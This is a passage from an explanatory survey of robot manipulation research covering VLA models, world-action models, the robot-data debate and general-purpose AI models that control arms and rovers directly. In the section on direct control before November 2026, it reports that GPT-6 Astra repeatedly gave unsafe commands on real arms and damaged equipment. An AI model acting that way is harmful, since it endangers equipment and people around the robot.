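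For new tasks, and for familiar tasks on a robot that had never done them, success rates were mostly between 60% and 80%. The clearest test of a familiar task on a new robot was folding a T-shirt with a pair of UR5e industrial arms. The company had collected its folding data mainly with much smaller, lighter arms, and had none from the UR5e. The training data did include the UR5e doing other jobs, such as putting a pouch in a backpack.

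With generated goal images, π0.7 folded the shirt successfully in 80% of attempts. Success meant full marks, which required three folds, each aligned to within five inches, and the top score for the final result. Ten of the company's most experienced teleoperators, who averaged 375 hours of practice, tried the same task three times each. None had folded a shirt with these arms before, and they got no warm-up. They succeeded in 80.6% of attempts. With partial credit included, they earned 90.9% of the available points, against 85.6% for π0.7.

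The result is impressive but imprecise. Thirty attempts with a success rate of 80% give a 95% confidence interval of about 61% to 92%, and the paper doesn't state how many attempts the robot made. Thirty attempts also can't give a rate of 80.6%, since 24 successes make 80% and 25 make 83.3%. Either the number of attempts or the scoring must have differed slightly from the description. The operators could all have folded the shirt by hand, but they were at a disadvantage with the arms, which are heavy and hard to steer. They would probably have improved with practice.

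π0.7 did not simply replay the small robot's movements. The human operators of the smaller arms often tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, while π0.7 made the UR5e grasp the cloth from directly above, which suits its longer arms better.

π0.7 also follows instructions that conflict with its training. In its data, robots put rubbish in the bin and dirty dishes in a tub. When told to do the opposite, it did much better than the company's earlier models, which tended to repeat the pattern from training. In another test, the robot had to move food from the microwave to the fridge after training only on the reverse, and it did this well only with the generated goal images.

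### Was the air fryer task new?

Ai and colleagues also asked π0.7 to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which they had collected no demonstrations. With only that instruction, the robot did just part of the task, after a few false starts. It did much better when a person coached it one step at a time, with instructions such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato". After several coaching sessions, the team trained a higher-level policy to give these instructions itself. The robot then performed about as well without the coach, and nobody had to teleoperate it at any stage.

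The best-known figures for this task come from a company researcher's interview with TechCrunch, which appears in BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*. The robot succeeded 5% of the time in an early experiment. After the team spent about half an hour improving how it explained the task to the model, the success rate rose to 95%. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) instead describes 5% as the success rate without instructions and 95% as the rate with human guidance. The first version fits the interview better, since the researcher blamed the team's own poor prompts.

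Neither the 5% nor the 95% appears in the paper, which charts only average progress on this task. The robot earns a point each for opening the fryer, picking up the potato, putting it in and closing the fryer. If it stops with the potato in its gripper, it has made 50% progress but has not succeeded. Because the number of attempts behind the two percentages isn't given, they are best treated as an anecdote about how much the wording of a prompt can matter.

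Whether the task was really new is also disputed. Physical Intelligence's announcement of the model, *π0.7* (2026), describes how the company searched its training data for air fryers. It found two of its own recordings in which a robot closes one, and some material in DROID, a public dataset recorded with Franka arms. The company considered these quite different from what its robot did in the test. But The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that in the DROID video, the arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside. Those steps make up most of the test task, which used a sweet potato instead of a bottle.

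So the training data included every main part of the job, though on different robots and in separate recordings, and the coach supplied the order of the steps. The model still had to generalise to some extent to turn those instructions into the right movements for a different robot, and the company's two previous models did very poorly with the same coaching. Ai and colleagues concede that they can't be sure which tasks are unseen in such a large dataset. They argue that generalisation consists of recombining familiar skills, and that users benefit either way. That is reasonable, but it doesn't help a user predict which new tasks will work. The shirt test is better evidence of generalisation, because it's much easier to check which robots a company has used to fold laundry than to search all its recordings for anything that resembles an air fryer.

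### Newer models

Physical Intelligence has not announced a named model since π0.7. In October 2026, it began letting other companies tune its newest model with their own demonstrations. Its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) calls this only the "latest model" and gives no success rates.

Google DeepMind has released two newer VLAs. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026) announced the first in July. The model can control an entire humanoid, including the legs and fingers, though ETV Bharat's *Gemini Robotics 2* (2026) reports that the company still wants it to move faster. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* shows that results in DeepMind's own tests vary greatly between tasks.

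| Robot | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo humanoid with Inspire hands | Pick objects from a shelf | 76.3% |
| | Pick objects from a table | 68.4% |
| | Pick objects from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo humanoid with Sharpa hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| | Close a rubbish bag | 44% |
| | Seal a ziplock bag | 40% |
| | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Use a dustpan | 32% |
| Franka Duo arms with two-fingered grippers | Insert parts precisely | 89.6% |
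| | Sort tools into sets | 78.9% |
| | Pick up and place objects | 74.2% |

The Sharpa hands have five fingers and 22 degrees of freedom (independent ways to move), which makes them more versatile than a gripper but gives the policy much more to control. Screwing in a bulb is probably harder than unscrewing it because the robot first has to line up the threads.

Parada (2026) announced the second model on November 10 in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box and moving liquid with a pipette. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026), the model's success rates were 30% to 100% higher than those of earlier versions, depending on the task. If that increase is relative, a task that used to succeed 40% of the time would now succeed 52% to 80% of the time. The model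 also worked 20% to 30% faster. So far, only DeepMind's robotics partners have access to it.

In a pilot at Mercedes-Benz factories, humanoids running the new model sorted parts into trays with 96% success after a few weeks of additional training. DeepMind director Kanishka Rao expects the last 4% to be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*. Carolina Parada added that developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do many different tasks. The model runs on cloud servers, so network delays slow its responses.

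### Predicting the scene as well as the movement

A VLA goes directly from what the robot senses to what it should do. A world-action model (WAM) also predicts how the scene will change. Zhang and colleagues, who call these systems video-action models, split the prediction into two parts:

p(next view, action | past) = p(next view | past) × p(action | past, next view)

The first part, video generation, predicts what the robot will see. For a robot reaching for a cup, this might be a view with the fingers around the handle. The second part, inverse dynamics, finds the movement that would lead from the current view to the predicted one. Some WAMs, such as DreamZero, generate the video and actions together in a single stream. LingBot-VA, from the robotics company Robbyant, uses two linked networks, one for each part.

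π0.7 comes close to this design when it uses goal images, since a separate model predicts the view and the policy then finds the movement. Ai and colleagues found that the policy trained much faster with goal images, because working out how to get from one known view to another is an easier problem. They included the images in only a quarter of the training examples. A WAM makes the prediction itself part of the policy's training.

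WAMs are attractive mainly because they can learn from ordinary video, which is far more plentiful than robot data. Most start as video-generation models, so they already encode some information about how objects move. But a video of someone pouring tea contains no record of motor commands, so it can't directly teach a WAM to produce them.

Zhang and colleagues' LingBot-VA 2.0 derives codes from video that can serve as a substitute for recorded actions. One network compares two successive moments in a video and summarises the change between them in a short code. A second network has to reconstruct the later moment from the earlier one and the code. Because the code is too short to store the whole later image, it has to describe what changed. One possible weakness is that the scene can change for reasons unrelated to the hands, such as camera movement.

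Generating video is also slow, and the predictions can drift from reality. LingBot-VA 2.0 predicts ahead while the robot is moving, then corrects its prediction with each new camera image. Successive images look so alike that a network can score well by copying the last one, so the model is trained to predict several chunks ahead.

Zhang and colleagues report that the system can learn a new task from 10 to 15 demonstrations and can issue up to 225 commands per second. They also found that it clearly outperformed π0.5. But Physical Intelligence released π0.5 in April 2025, a year before π0.7, so we can't tell from this comparison whether WAMs are better than the best VLAs.

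### The dispute over data

Robot models have far less data to learn from than language models. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in *Science Robotics* in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model, and there is no comparable store of robot data. At 250 words per minute, day and night, 100,000 years of reading comes to about 13 trillion words.

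It also comes to 876 million hours. If RT-2's 130,000 demonstrations averaged half a minute each, they total about 1,100 hours. Figure trained the first version of Helix on about 500 hours. Teleoperation alone would close the gap very slowly, because an hour of steering produces only an hour of data. If 10,000 people each steered a robot for 2,000 hours a year, they would need about 44 years to record 876 million hours.

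Goldberg doubts that other sources can make up the difference soon. Video doesn't show a hand's exact movements in three dimensions, and simulation has worked much better for walking and acrobatics than for handling objects. He recommends "good old-fashioned engineering", which relies on explicit models of geometry and physics, along with conventional planning and control. Engineers would use these methods to make robots reliable enough for customers to buy, and the robots would then collect data as they worked. One of his examples is Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded and whose machines sort parcels.

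Many developers of VLAs and WAMs are more optimistic about the alternatives. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence published research on how the ability to learn from videos of people emerges as robot models grow. LingBot-VA 2.0's method of inferring actions would allow training on far more video. However, neither approach provides the sense of touch that Rodney Brooks considers essential.

DeepMind trained Gemini Robotics 2.5 partly on simulated data. It used its general-purpose model, Gemini 4 Argon, to turn a recording of a real scene into a detailed virtual copy and generate thousands of practice attempts. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) reports that the company combined these with real demonstrations and a touch dataset covering 5,000 hours of manipulation. DeepMind's results suggest that simulation is becoming useful for teaching robots more than walking,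 but they don't show how much it contributed relative to the other data.

The evidence for learning from robots' own experience is stronger, because Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 without this data and found that it performed worse. Nobody has to steer the robot to collect such data, although people still have to label its quality and the mistakes. One of Physical Intelligence's partners, which uses robots to pack online orders, had found the work impossible to automate with conventional methods because the items and packaging varied too much. It says that VLAs improve "with data scale rather than engineering hours".

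Goldberg's 100,000 years probably overstates how much robot data is necessary. A VLA doesn't need robot data to learn what a cup is or what "largest plate" means, because it has already learned this from images and text. Some hours of robot data are also more useful than others. Ai and colleagues trained one version of π0.7 without the most varied 20% of its robot data and another without a random 20%. The first did much worse on new tasks, although both versions had the same amount of data.

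But Goldberg makes a good argument about reliability. A robot that succeeds at 60% to 80% of new tasks would need constant attention in a factory, and DeepMind's 96% success rate was for a single job after extra training. The newest systems also still use conventional engineering. π0.7 relies on a PD controller and, when it outputs gripper poses, on inverse kinematics.

The two sides agree that working robots could eventually supply much of the data. A million robots, each working 2,000 hours a year, would record 876 million hours in a little over five months. The two sides disagree about how to get that many robots doing useful work. Goldberg would engineer them for particular jobs first, while Physical Intelligence offers a general model that customers adapt by collecting demonstrations, testing the result and using the failures to decide what to record next. If variety matters as much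 as the π0.7 experiment suggests, a million robots sorting parcels would help much less than a million doing many different jobs.

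## General-purpose AI models that control robots directly

Goldberg's data gap matters only if a robot's skill has to come from robot data. General-purpose AI models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini have no special training in robot control, but they can interpret camera images, write code and work out geometry. In 2026, researchers found that these abilities are enough to operate a robot arm. By November, the best such system succeeded far more often than trained robot policies on unfamiliar tabletop tasks, though it took several times as long.

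### Three ways to use a general-purpose model

*On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, distinguishes three ways to connect a general-purpose AI model to a robot. In one, skill orchestration, engineers supply a set of ready-made skills, such as grasping and placing, and the model chooses which to run next. Google's SayCan (2022) worked this way. The model can change its plan when something goes wrong, but the robot can't do anything outside the set.

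In program synthesis, the model writes a control program before the robot starts to move. Code as Policies (2023) is a well-known example. The program can respond to camera input, but only in ways the model wrote into it.

In direct control, the model stays in the loop and commands each movement after seeing the result of the last one. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) defines this as a cycle in which the model produces

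a_t = π(G, o_t, h_t)

Here G is the instruction, o_t is the current camera view, h_t is the history of the attempt so far, and a_t is the next command. A general-purpose model writes its commands as text, for example as coordinates for the hand, so unlike a VLA it needs no action expert.

All three approaches need a harness, the software that gives the model its observations and tools and carries out its commands. In direct control, the harness usually handles the inverse kinematics, so the model only has to decide where the hand should go.

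### Project Fetch

Anthropic, which makes Claude, first tested whether the model could help people program a robot. *Project Fetch* (2025) describes a one-day trial that August with eight of the company's researchers, none of them robotics experts. The organisers randomly divided them into two teams of four and gave each team a four-legged robot, but only one team could use Claude. Each team had to make its robot bring a beach ball back to a patch of artificial grass. The teams did this first with the manufacturer's hand controller, then with their own software, and finally tried to do it with nobody steering.

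The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both finished, the Claude team took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot and its sensors. The other team believed a false claim on the internet, gave up on the easiest way to connect and still had not connected by lunchtime, so the organisers gave it a hint. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself.

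The Claude team also told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser caught the robot and switched it off. The team had made an arithmetic mistake, and the robot followed its program exactly.

The trial had only two teams, so it couldn't measure Claude's benefit precisely. Before it began, the organisers had checked whether Claude Opus 4.1 could do the work alone, but the model got stuck connecting to the robot. *Project Fetch: Phase two* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, June 2026) reported the same test with Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, entered the first prompt, approved commands and told the model when to go on to the next task, and Opus 4.7 did everything else.

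Opus 4.7 took 9 minutes 35 seconds to finish the four tasks that both teams had completed. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes, and the team without it 361. Opus 4.7 also wrote less code, at 1,045 lines compared with 10,309 for the team with Claude.

These tasks included reading the robot's camera and its lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances. They were mostly software work, which language models were already good at. Opus 4.7 still could not fetch the ball. It got the robot behind the ball but controlled the pushes poorly. People using a hand controller controlled the ball by watching where each nudge sent it and adjusting the next one. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that fetched the ball without a driver, so the robot itself was able to do the task.

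### Two drives on Mars

A radio signal from Earth takes about 20 minutes to reach Mars, so human drivers can't watch each of a rover's movements as it happens. They plan its route in advance as a series of waypoints. In December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover followed waypoints that Claude had chosen. It drove 210 metres on December 8 and 246 metres on December 10, according to NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026).

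Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes how Claude planned a drive for a Mars rover. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) gave Claude data and guidance from years of driving the rover. Claude analysed images taken from orbit, joined ten-metre segments into a path, and criticised and revised its own draft. It then wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which NASA uses only for its rovers.

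The engineers ran these commands through JPL's simulation of the rover, which checked more than 500,000 variables. They also reviewed the route and made small changes. In one narrow corridor, ground-level photographs that Claude hadn't seen showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly, so they split that part of the route into shorter segments. NASA JPL describes the route as made without the input of human planners. This is true of Claude's draft, but the commands sent to Mars included the engineers' small changes.

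Between waypoints, the rover's own AutoNav system, not Claude, steered around obstacles. Both drives succeeded, but two drives are little evidence of how often Claude would plan a dangerous route, especially since people would probably have corrected such a route before sending it to the rover. JPL's engineers estimate that using Claude would halve the time it takes to plan a route.

### Direct control before November 2026

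Early results for direct control were poor. In *Claude plays robotics* (July 2026), Berman, Ilie and colleagues had several models control a simulated arm in 40 kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in 5.5% of its attempts, and several models succeeded in none.

Legged robots were even harder to control. A four-legged robot needs about 83 commands per second to keep its balance, but the models took 2.5 to 5 seconds to produce each one. The team therefore paused the simulation while each model worked out its next command. Even with these pauses, no model got a humanoid robot up from the floor.

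A July result suggested that the models understood what to do but had trouble measuring where things were. The team added a cursor that the model could place on the gripper camera's image to identify an object and read its distance. This raised Mythos Preview's success rate on ten tasks from 6% to 32%.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, controls robots much better than the company's earlier GPT-5.5. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested it on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. Astra succeeded in 472 of 2,100 trials, or 22.5%, compared with 0.9% for GPT-5.5 using the same harness. Astra also scored higher than all 40 trained policies on the public leaderboard, including π0.5 at 6.9%.

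Astra's results varied widely around its average. It pushed a T-shaped block into place in 60% of trials, while no trained policy exceeded 1%. But it built a tower of blocks in only 2%, against 79% for the best trained policy, and in one attempt it knocked over the tower while reaching for the next block. It did badly whenever a task required precision, a moving target or close coordination of both arms. The comparison favoured Astra slightly, because its prompt included a description of each task and how the benchmark scored it. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested Astra on real arms, it repeatedly gave unsafe commands and damaged equipment. Nobody was hurt, but the team stopped the trials.

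In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on real hardware. Each model had 20 attempts at each of six RoboDojo tasks, with at most 40 actions per attempt. The best models earned 45% to 48% of the available points, counting partial progress, but they seldom finished a task. The exception was stacking bowls, which five of the models did in at least 70% of attempts. They succeeded partly because they lifted each bowl slightly to check their grip, as the bowl's wall was so thin that the gripper gave the same reading whether it held the bowl or nothing.

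Leet and colleagues estimate that the best score doubled every 54 days between July and October. That trend can't last long, since a score of 48% can double only once. The scores also call for caution because GPT-6 Astra graded the videos of every attempt, including its own.

### What Apple's harness supplies and withholds

Apple's AMP1 is a harness that can work with different models. Bagherieh and colleagues gave it no grasping, pushing or placing skills. The model acts by writing Python code, which runs in an interpreter that keeps earlier results throughout the attempt. The code can request camera images, depth measurements, the calibration data that relate each pixel to a direction in space, and the positions of the robot's joints. The harness also combines the depth measurements into a list of objects with their sizes, colours and positions. The model can correct this list, which can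 be wrong when, for example, two objects touch.

To move the arm, the model writes a series of waypoints. Each one specifies a pose for the hand, a time of arrival, and whether the gripper should be open or closed. The harness fills in the movement between them with a smooth curve:

position = start + (10u³ − 15u⁴ + 6u⁵) × (end − start)

Here u is the fraction of the time that has passed. If the hand has two seconds to travel 40 cm, it covers about 4 cm in the first half second and 20 cm by the end of the first second. It slows down in the same way at the end. The harness then calculates the joint angles for every step, and rejects the whole movement if the arm can't reach every pose or would have to move too fast. It checks for collisions only when the model requests it.

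A simulated attempt to put a banana in a bowl took eight rounds of code. The model read the instruction, looked at the scene and measured the banana. A curved banana's centre may lie outside the fruit, so the model aimed for the point on the banana nearest its centre. A preview showed that the gripper would hit the table, so the model raised the grasp slightly. After the lift, the gripper had closed further, which suggested that the banana had slipped or turned. The model therefore checked the bowl's position again, allowed for the banana hanging lower, and released it over the bowl.

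### The bowl that the robot couldn't grasp

One of the real tasks was "Put the bowl on the plate". The bowl lay upside down on top of a bin. It was wider than the gripper's 85 mm opening, and its rim was flat against the bin, so the fingers couldn't get underneath.

In one attempt, the model concluded from its measurements that the gripper could not grasp the bowl but could hold the plate by its rim. It wrote that "pushing the bowl off the bin edge would drop it onto the plate". The arm gripped the plate and slid it against the side of the bin. The model then calculated that the direction from the centre of the bowl to the centre of the plate matched the direction in which the arm could push. With the gripper open, the arm pushed the bowl across the bin until it fell onto the plate, without ever holding it.

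In another attempt, the arm pushed the bowl until part of the rim stuck out beyond the bin, then gripped the rim and lifted the bowl onto the plate. The prompt described neither method.

AMP1 succeeded in seven of nine attempts at this task, and in the other two the bowl rolled off the table. The trained policies often kept trying an impossible grasp until time ran out. But AMP1's successful attempts took eight minutes on average, and the arm moved for only 74 seconds of that.

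### Results on real arms

Bagherieh and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 12 tasks, with nine trials of each. They used three copies of the same equipment, a Franka arm with a two-fingered gripper and three cameras. The copies differed in background, calibration and wear. The tests were zero-shot, here meaning that the model had no demonstrations of the tasks, no training on them and no practice. For comparison, the team also ran π0.5 and FLUX 3 Action, a WAM from the German company Black Forest Labs. The table shows half of the tasks and the total for all 12.

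| Task | π0.5 | FLUX 3 Action | AMP1 | AMP1's average time per success (moving + reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cube and a banana in a bowl | 9/9 | 9/9 | 9/9 | 44 + 138 s |
| Pack canned food into a bin | 2/9 | 7/9 | 9/9 | 54 + 154 s |
| Put all the tools except the hammer in a bin | 3/9 | 2/9 | 9/9 | 102 + 301 s |
| Pour cubes onto a plate | 1/9 | 5/9 | 7/9 | 39 + 196 s |
| Put the bowl on the plate | 2/9 | 0/9 | 7/9 | 74 + 410 s |
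| Cover three cubes with cups, then uncover the yellow one | 0/9 | 0/9 | 9/9 | 90 + 136 s |
| All 12 tasks | 30/108 | 49/108 | 104/108 | 69 + 211 s |

In total, 104 of 108 trials succeeded, a rate of 96% (95% confidence interval about 91% to 99%). The results for single tasks are much less certain, because nine successes in nine trials are compatible with a true rate as low as 66%.

AMP1 also had an advantage over the trained policies. When a Franka arm bumps into something, its controller stops it until software clears the error. AMP1 could clear the error and continue, but for the two policies such a stop ended the trial. Under the same rule, AMP1 succeeded in 94 of 108 trials (87%). Most of the difference came from packing cans, where it succeeded in only three of nine trials without error recovery.

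The 94 successes make the fairer comparison. They leave AMP1 with 14 failures, against 59 for FLUX 3 Action and 78 for π0.5, so it failed about four to six times less often. The paper's headline claim of 15 to 20 times fewer failures depends on the error recovery. But any robot that works unattended will need to recover from bumps, and AMP1 could do so when the model had the right function to call.

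Bagherieh and colleagues used π0.5 as a baseline rather than the newer π0.7, so the size of AMP1's lead over the best VLAs is unknown. But FLUX 3 Action, a baseline from 2026, failed more than half of its trials.

Apple's team also designed the tasks, many of which require working out what to move or how to grasp it. All three systems succeeded every time at putting the cube and the banana in the bowl. Every trial took place on a tabletop with the same type of arm, and the objects mostly stayed still until the robot touched them. The trials therefore provide little evidence about performance with fragile items, moving targets or other types of robot.

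### RoboLab-120, and how much the model matters

Larger tests in simulation address some of these doubts. RoboLab-120 consists of 120 tabletop tasks for a simulated Franka arm, and Apple's team ran ten attempts at each. AMP1 succeeded in 85.6% of attempts with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 82.8% with Opus 5.5. The best VLA on the public leaderboard succeeded in 49.2%, and the best WAM, FLUX 3 Action, in 42.9%. Vaguer instructions lowered FLUX 3 Action's success rate to 28.4%, while AMP1 with Gemini 4 Argon still reached 84.0%.

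Bagherieh and colleagues examined all 173 failures with Gemini 4 Argon and attributed 121 to the benchmark. In 44 of these, the benchmark's automatic checker had rejected a correct result. Correcting these errors would raise the success rate to 89.3%. The other 77 involved objects poorly suited to the gripper, such as a pomegranate 115 mm wide. The case for excusing these failures is weaker, because the model sometimes succeeded with such objects. It lifted a bagel by putting one finger through the hole, and rolled the pomegranate up the wall of a crate. The 89.3% rate is therefore easier to defend than the 96.2% the paper also reports, which excludes every affected task.

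The team then tested different models with the same harness. Success rates ranged from 12.8%, with a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to 85.6%. Among Claude models, Opus 4.5 reached 35.2%, the small Haiku 5.5 reached 51.6% and Opus 5.5 reached 82.8%. A newer general-purpose model can therefore make the same arm much more capable without anyone collecting robot data.

A limited harness can evidently hide most of what a model can do. Bagherieh and colleagues tested Opus 5.5 on 30 of the RoboLab tasks in two harnesses. It succeeded in 84.7% of attempts in AMP1, but only 25.3% in Astranomy, a harness from the chipmaker NVIDIA in which the model chooses one small movement at a time and can't run code. This comparison suggests that their conclusion that the model matters far more than any change to the harness is too strong. A limited harness may also be part of the reason why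 Berman and colleagues got such low figures in July.

More help from the harness can also make a model perform worse. When the team added ready-made routines for grasping and placing, the weakest model gained 17.6 percentage points, but the four strongest models lost up to 7.5. A routine that retries on its own after a failure returns only the final result, and the stronger models did better when they could see each mistake and correct it.

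### Working without depth or calibration

AMP1's depth measurements explain little of its lead over VLAs, which usually have only ordinary colour images. When the team removed the depth measurements, Opus 5.5's success rate on RoboLab-120 fell from 82.8% to 81.1%. Removing the calibration data as well lowered it to 75.8%, still well above any trained policy.

The model used camera images to calculate the missing data. To measure depth, it found the same point in two images and calculated where the lines of sight crossed. When it had no calibration data, it moved the wrist camera to several known positions, matched features between the pictures, and solved for the camera's properties. In one attempt, the first solution placed the camera 2.8 metres from the gripper. The model worked out that it had never tilted the camera, took two tilted pictures and got a sensible answer. Calibration took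 16 of the attempt's 44 calls to the model, all before the first grasp.

The average number of calls per attempt rose from 35 with full data to 46 without depth and 54 without calibration. Haiku 5.5 could not compensate in this way, and its success rate fell from 51.6% to 10.7%.

### Learning by writing notes

AMP1 normally carries nothing over from one attempt to the next. In a separate experiment on RoboDojo, Bagherieh and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 a folder for notes and code. The model practised a task in rounds of four attempts. After each round, one copy of the model read the records of all the attempts, learned which had succeeded, and updated the folder for the next round. Practice ended after 12 rounds, or earlier if the model judged itself ready. The model's parameters did not change during practice.

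On new arrangements of the same tasks, the success rate rose from 26.4% without the folder to 84.1% with it. The next-best system on the leaderboard scored 68.9%. One task was to take a mahjong tile from a stack and stand it at the end of a row. The instruction did not specify that the tile had to be the right way up. The model compared the final pictures from a success and a failure, and identified that the symbol was upside down in the failure. It traced the error to which end of the tile the gripper had held, and wrote down a rule. Its success rate on this task rose from 10% to 100%.

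A robot can learn this way without anyone demonstrating the task or retraining a model. But reaching 84.1% took up to 240 practice attempts per task, because the team repeated the whole process five times for each task and kept the folder that worked best in a separate test. The simulator also reset the scene each time and signalled whether the model had succeeded. With a real robot, a person or another machine would have to do both.

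In a second version of the experiment, which was closer to ordinary work, the model tried each of the 42 tasks only once, in random order, and kept notes on general lessons. Its success rate on all the tasks afterwards was 57.6%, and it also improved on tasks it had not yet tried. The notes helped other models too. Haiku 5.5 reached a success rate of 19.8% with notes from its own practice and 42.7% with notes written by Opus 5.5.

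### Away from the table

There is much less evidence about homes. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models could direct a robot through household errands and found that people were still better. A year later, AMP1 succeeded in 48 of 50 attempts at two tasks in a simulated home, where the robot had to drive around as well as use its arms.

*VIA* (2026) tested a harness that let two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, control robots in six simulated tabletop tasks and five tasks in which a real mobile robot had to drive and handle objects. With Codex, the success rate was 38% using the weakest of three OpenAI models, 73% using a stronger one and 100% using GPT-6 Astra. Most tasks cost a few dollars per success. The results are promising, but five real tasks cover very little of what happens in a home.

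Models still struggled to navigate buildings in July. Berman and colleagues asked several models to walk a real four-legged robot once around an office corridor using only its camera, and every model failed. Some missed a turn or wrongly concluded that they had already taken it. In another test, Claude Opus 4.6 judged that a rubbish bin was out of the robot's way, but the robot walked into it and dragged it for a couple of metres. Grok 4.1 Fast detected the table it was looking for reflected in a glass door and sent the robot charging at the glass. People stopped the robot both times.

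### What would make direct control fast enough

AMP1's successful trials on real arms took 280 seconds on average. The arm moved for 69 of those seconds, and reasoning, which includes running code and processing images, took the other 211. FLUX 3 Action averaged 44 seconds per success and π0.5 averaged 62, although these averages cover different tasks. On the cube and banana tasks, where every system succeeded every time, AMP1 took 182 seconds, FLUX 3 Action took 30 and π0.5 took 26. The trials had a five-minute limit that counted only the time when the robot was moving.

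A slow robot may be good enough for clearing a table overnight, but the delay also causes failures. The model can't change a movement while the arm is carrying it out, so it can't react when a cup starts to slip. Leet and colleagues found that long pauses could even stop the robot completely. While Gemini 4 Argon worked out its next command, the arms sometimes hung in positions that strained their motors, until one motor overheated.

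Faster models would solve part of the problem. If the reasoning in AMP1's trials had been ten times as fast, the average success would have taken about 90 seconds. Bagherieh and colleagues are optimistic because the price of a given level of AI ability has been falling roughly tenfold each year, but a cheaper model isn't necessarily faster. In tests by Leet and colleagues, Gemini 4 Argon had the highest score at a moderate price of $0.97 per completed step, but it was the slowest, at seven steps per hour. GPT-6 Astra, on a premium high-speed service, completed 54 steps per hour at $4.51 each. Models are still getting faster, as the fastest one released in July completed only 12 steps per hour.

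The harness can also call the model less often. In the RoboDojo experiment, saved code halved the number of calls after two rounds of practice. A model could also plan the next movement while the arm is carrying out the previous one, as π0.7 already does with its action chunks.

Neither change would let a language model balance a legged robot, which would need commands 200 to 400 times as often as the models in the July tests could give them. Balancing and catching a slipping cup both require fast reactions, which the model has to leave to something else. It could write a small feedback controller that runs on the robot. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) describes a harness in which GPT-6 Astra plans the task, checks progress and recovers from errors, while a policy trained on demonstrations makes the movements. Figure's Helix divides the work similarly between System 2 and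 System 1.

A slow model can also be used to train a faster one. In *World Action Agent*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded how large models operated a robot through their harness and used the recordings to train a model with 9 billion parameters, whose success rate on tasks unlike those in its training rose from 1.7% to 43.3%. *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) gives a general-purpose model a few successful demonstrations and has it produce new ones for training.

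If that works well, it would weaken Goldberg's argument about data, because a robot could record demonstrations without a person steering it. At 280 seconds per demonstration, one arm running nonstop could record about 300 a day, more than the 200 or so that the Toyota arm needed to learn a task. Someone would still have to put the objects back after every attempt.

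## How well robots handle objects: tests and trials

In results from 2026, AMP1 succeeded in 96% of its tabletop trials, while a humanoid running Gemini Robotics 2 used a dustpan successfully in only 32% of its trials. The two tests have little in common. Older contests are a better measure of progress because later robots have attempted similar work.

### Progress since 2015

In June 2015, the US defence research agency DARPA held the finals of a contest for disaster-response robots. Each robot had an hour to attempt eight tasks, including driving a vehicle, opening a door, turning a valve and cutting a hole in a wall. Three of the 23 teams finished all eight. The winner, a humanoid from the South Korean university KAIST, took just under 45 minutes. Operators directed the robots from a distance over a deliberately unreliable connection, so the contest tested remote control at least as much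 as autonomy. By September 2026, Figure's humanoids were making beds in unfamiliar homes without a human operator, though they failed about a third of the time.

Amazon held its first picking contest in May 2015. The robots had to take 12 listed products from a shelf within 20 minutes, and the teams knew in advance which products might appear. The winner, from the Technical University of Berlin, picked ten. In a later analysis, the organisers put the best robot at about 30 items an hour with a 16% failure rate, compared with about 400 an hour for a person. Robots now do picking as routine commercial work. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, reports that Amazon's Vulcan arm works at close to human speed. Roboticists interviewed for the review put the reliability of such warehouse robots above 99%.

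Progress with robot hands has been slower. In October 2019, OpenAI showed a five-fingered hand that could solve a Rubik's cube. A conventional algorithm worked out the solution, and a neural network trained in simulation moved the fingers. The hand solved 60% of cubes that needed 15 turns, but only 20% of the hardest ones, which needed 26. In 2026, the five-fingered hands that DeepMind tested with Gemini Robotics 2 nearly always unscrewed a light bulb but usually failed to screw one in.

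The first vision-language-action models (VLAs) made robots much better at handling unfamiliar objects and settings. In Google's 2023 tests, RT-2 succeeded in 62% of tasks with new objects, backgrounds or surroundings, compared with 32% for its predecessor. Three years later, π0.7 scored 60% to 80% on most new tasks, many of which were much longer than RT-2's.

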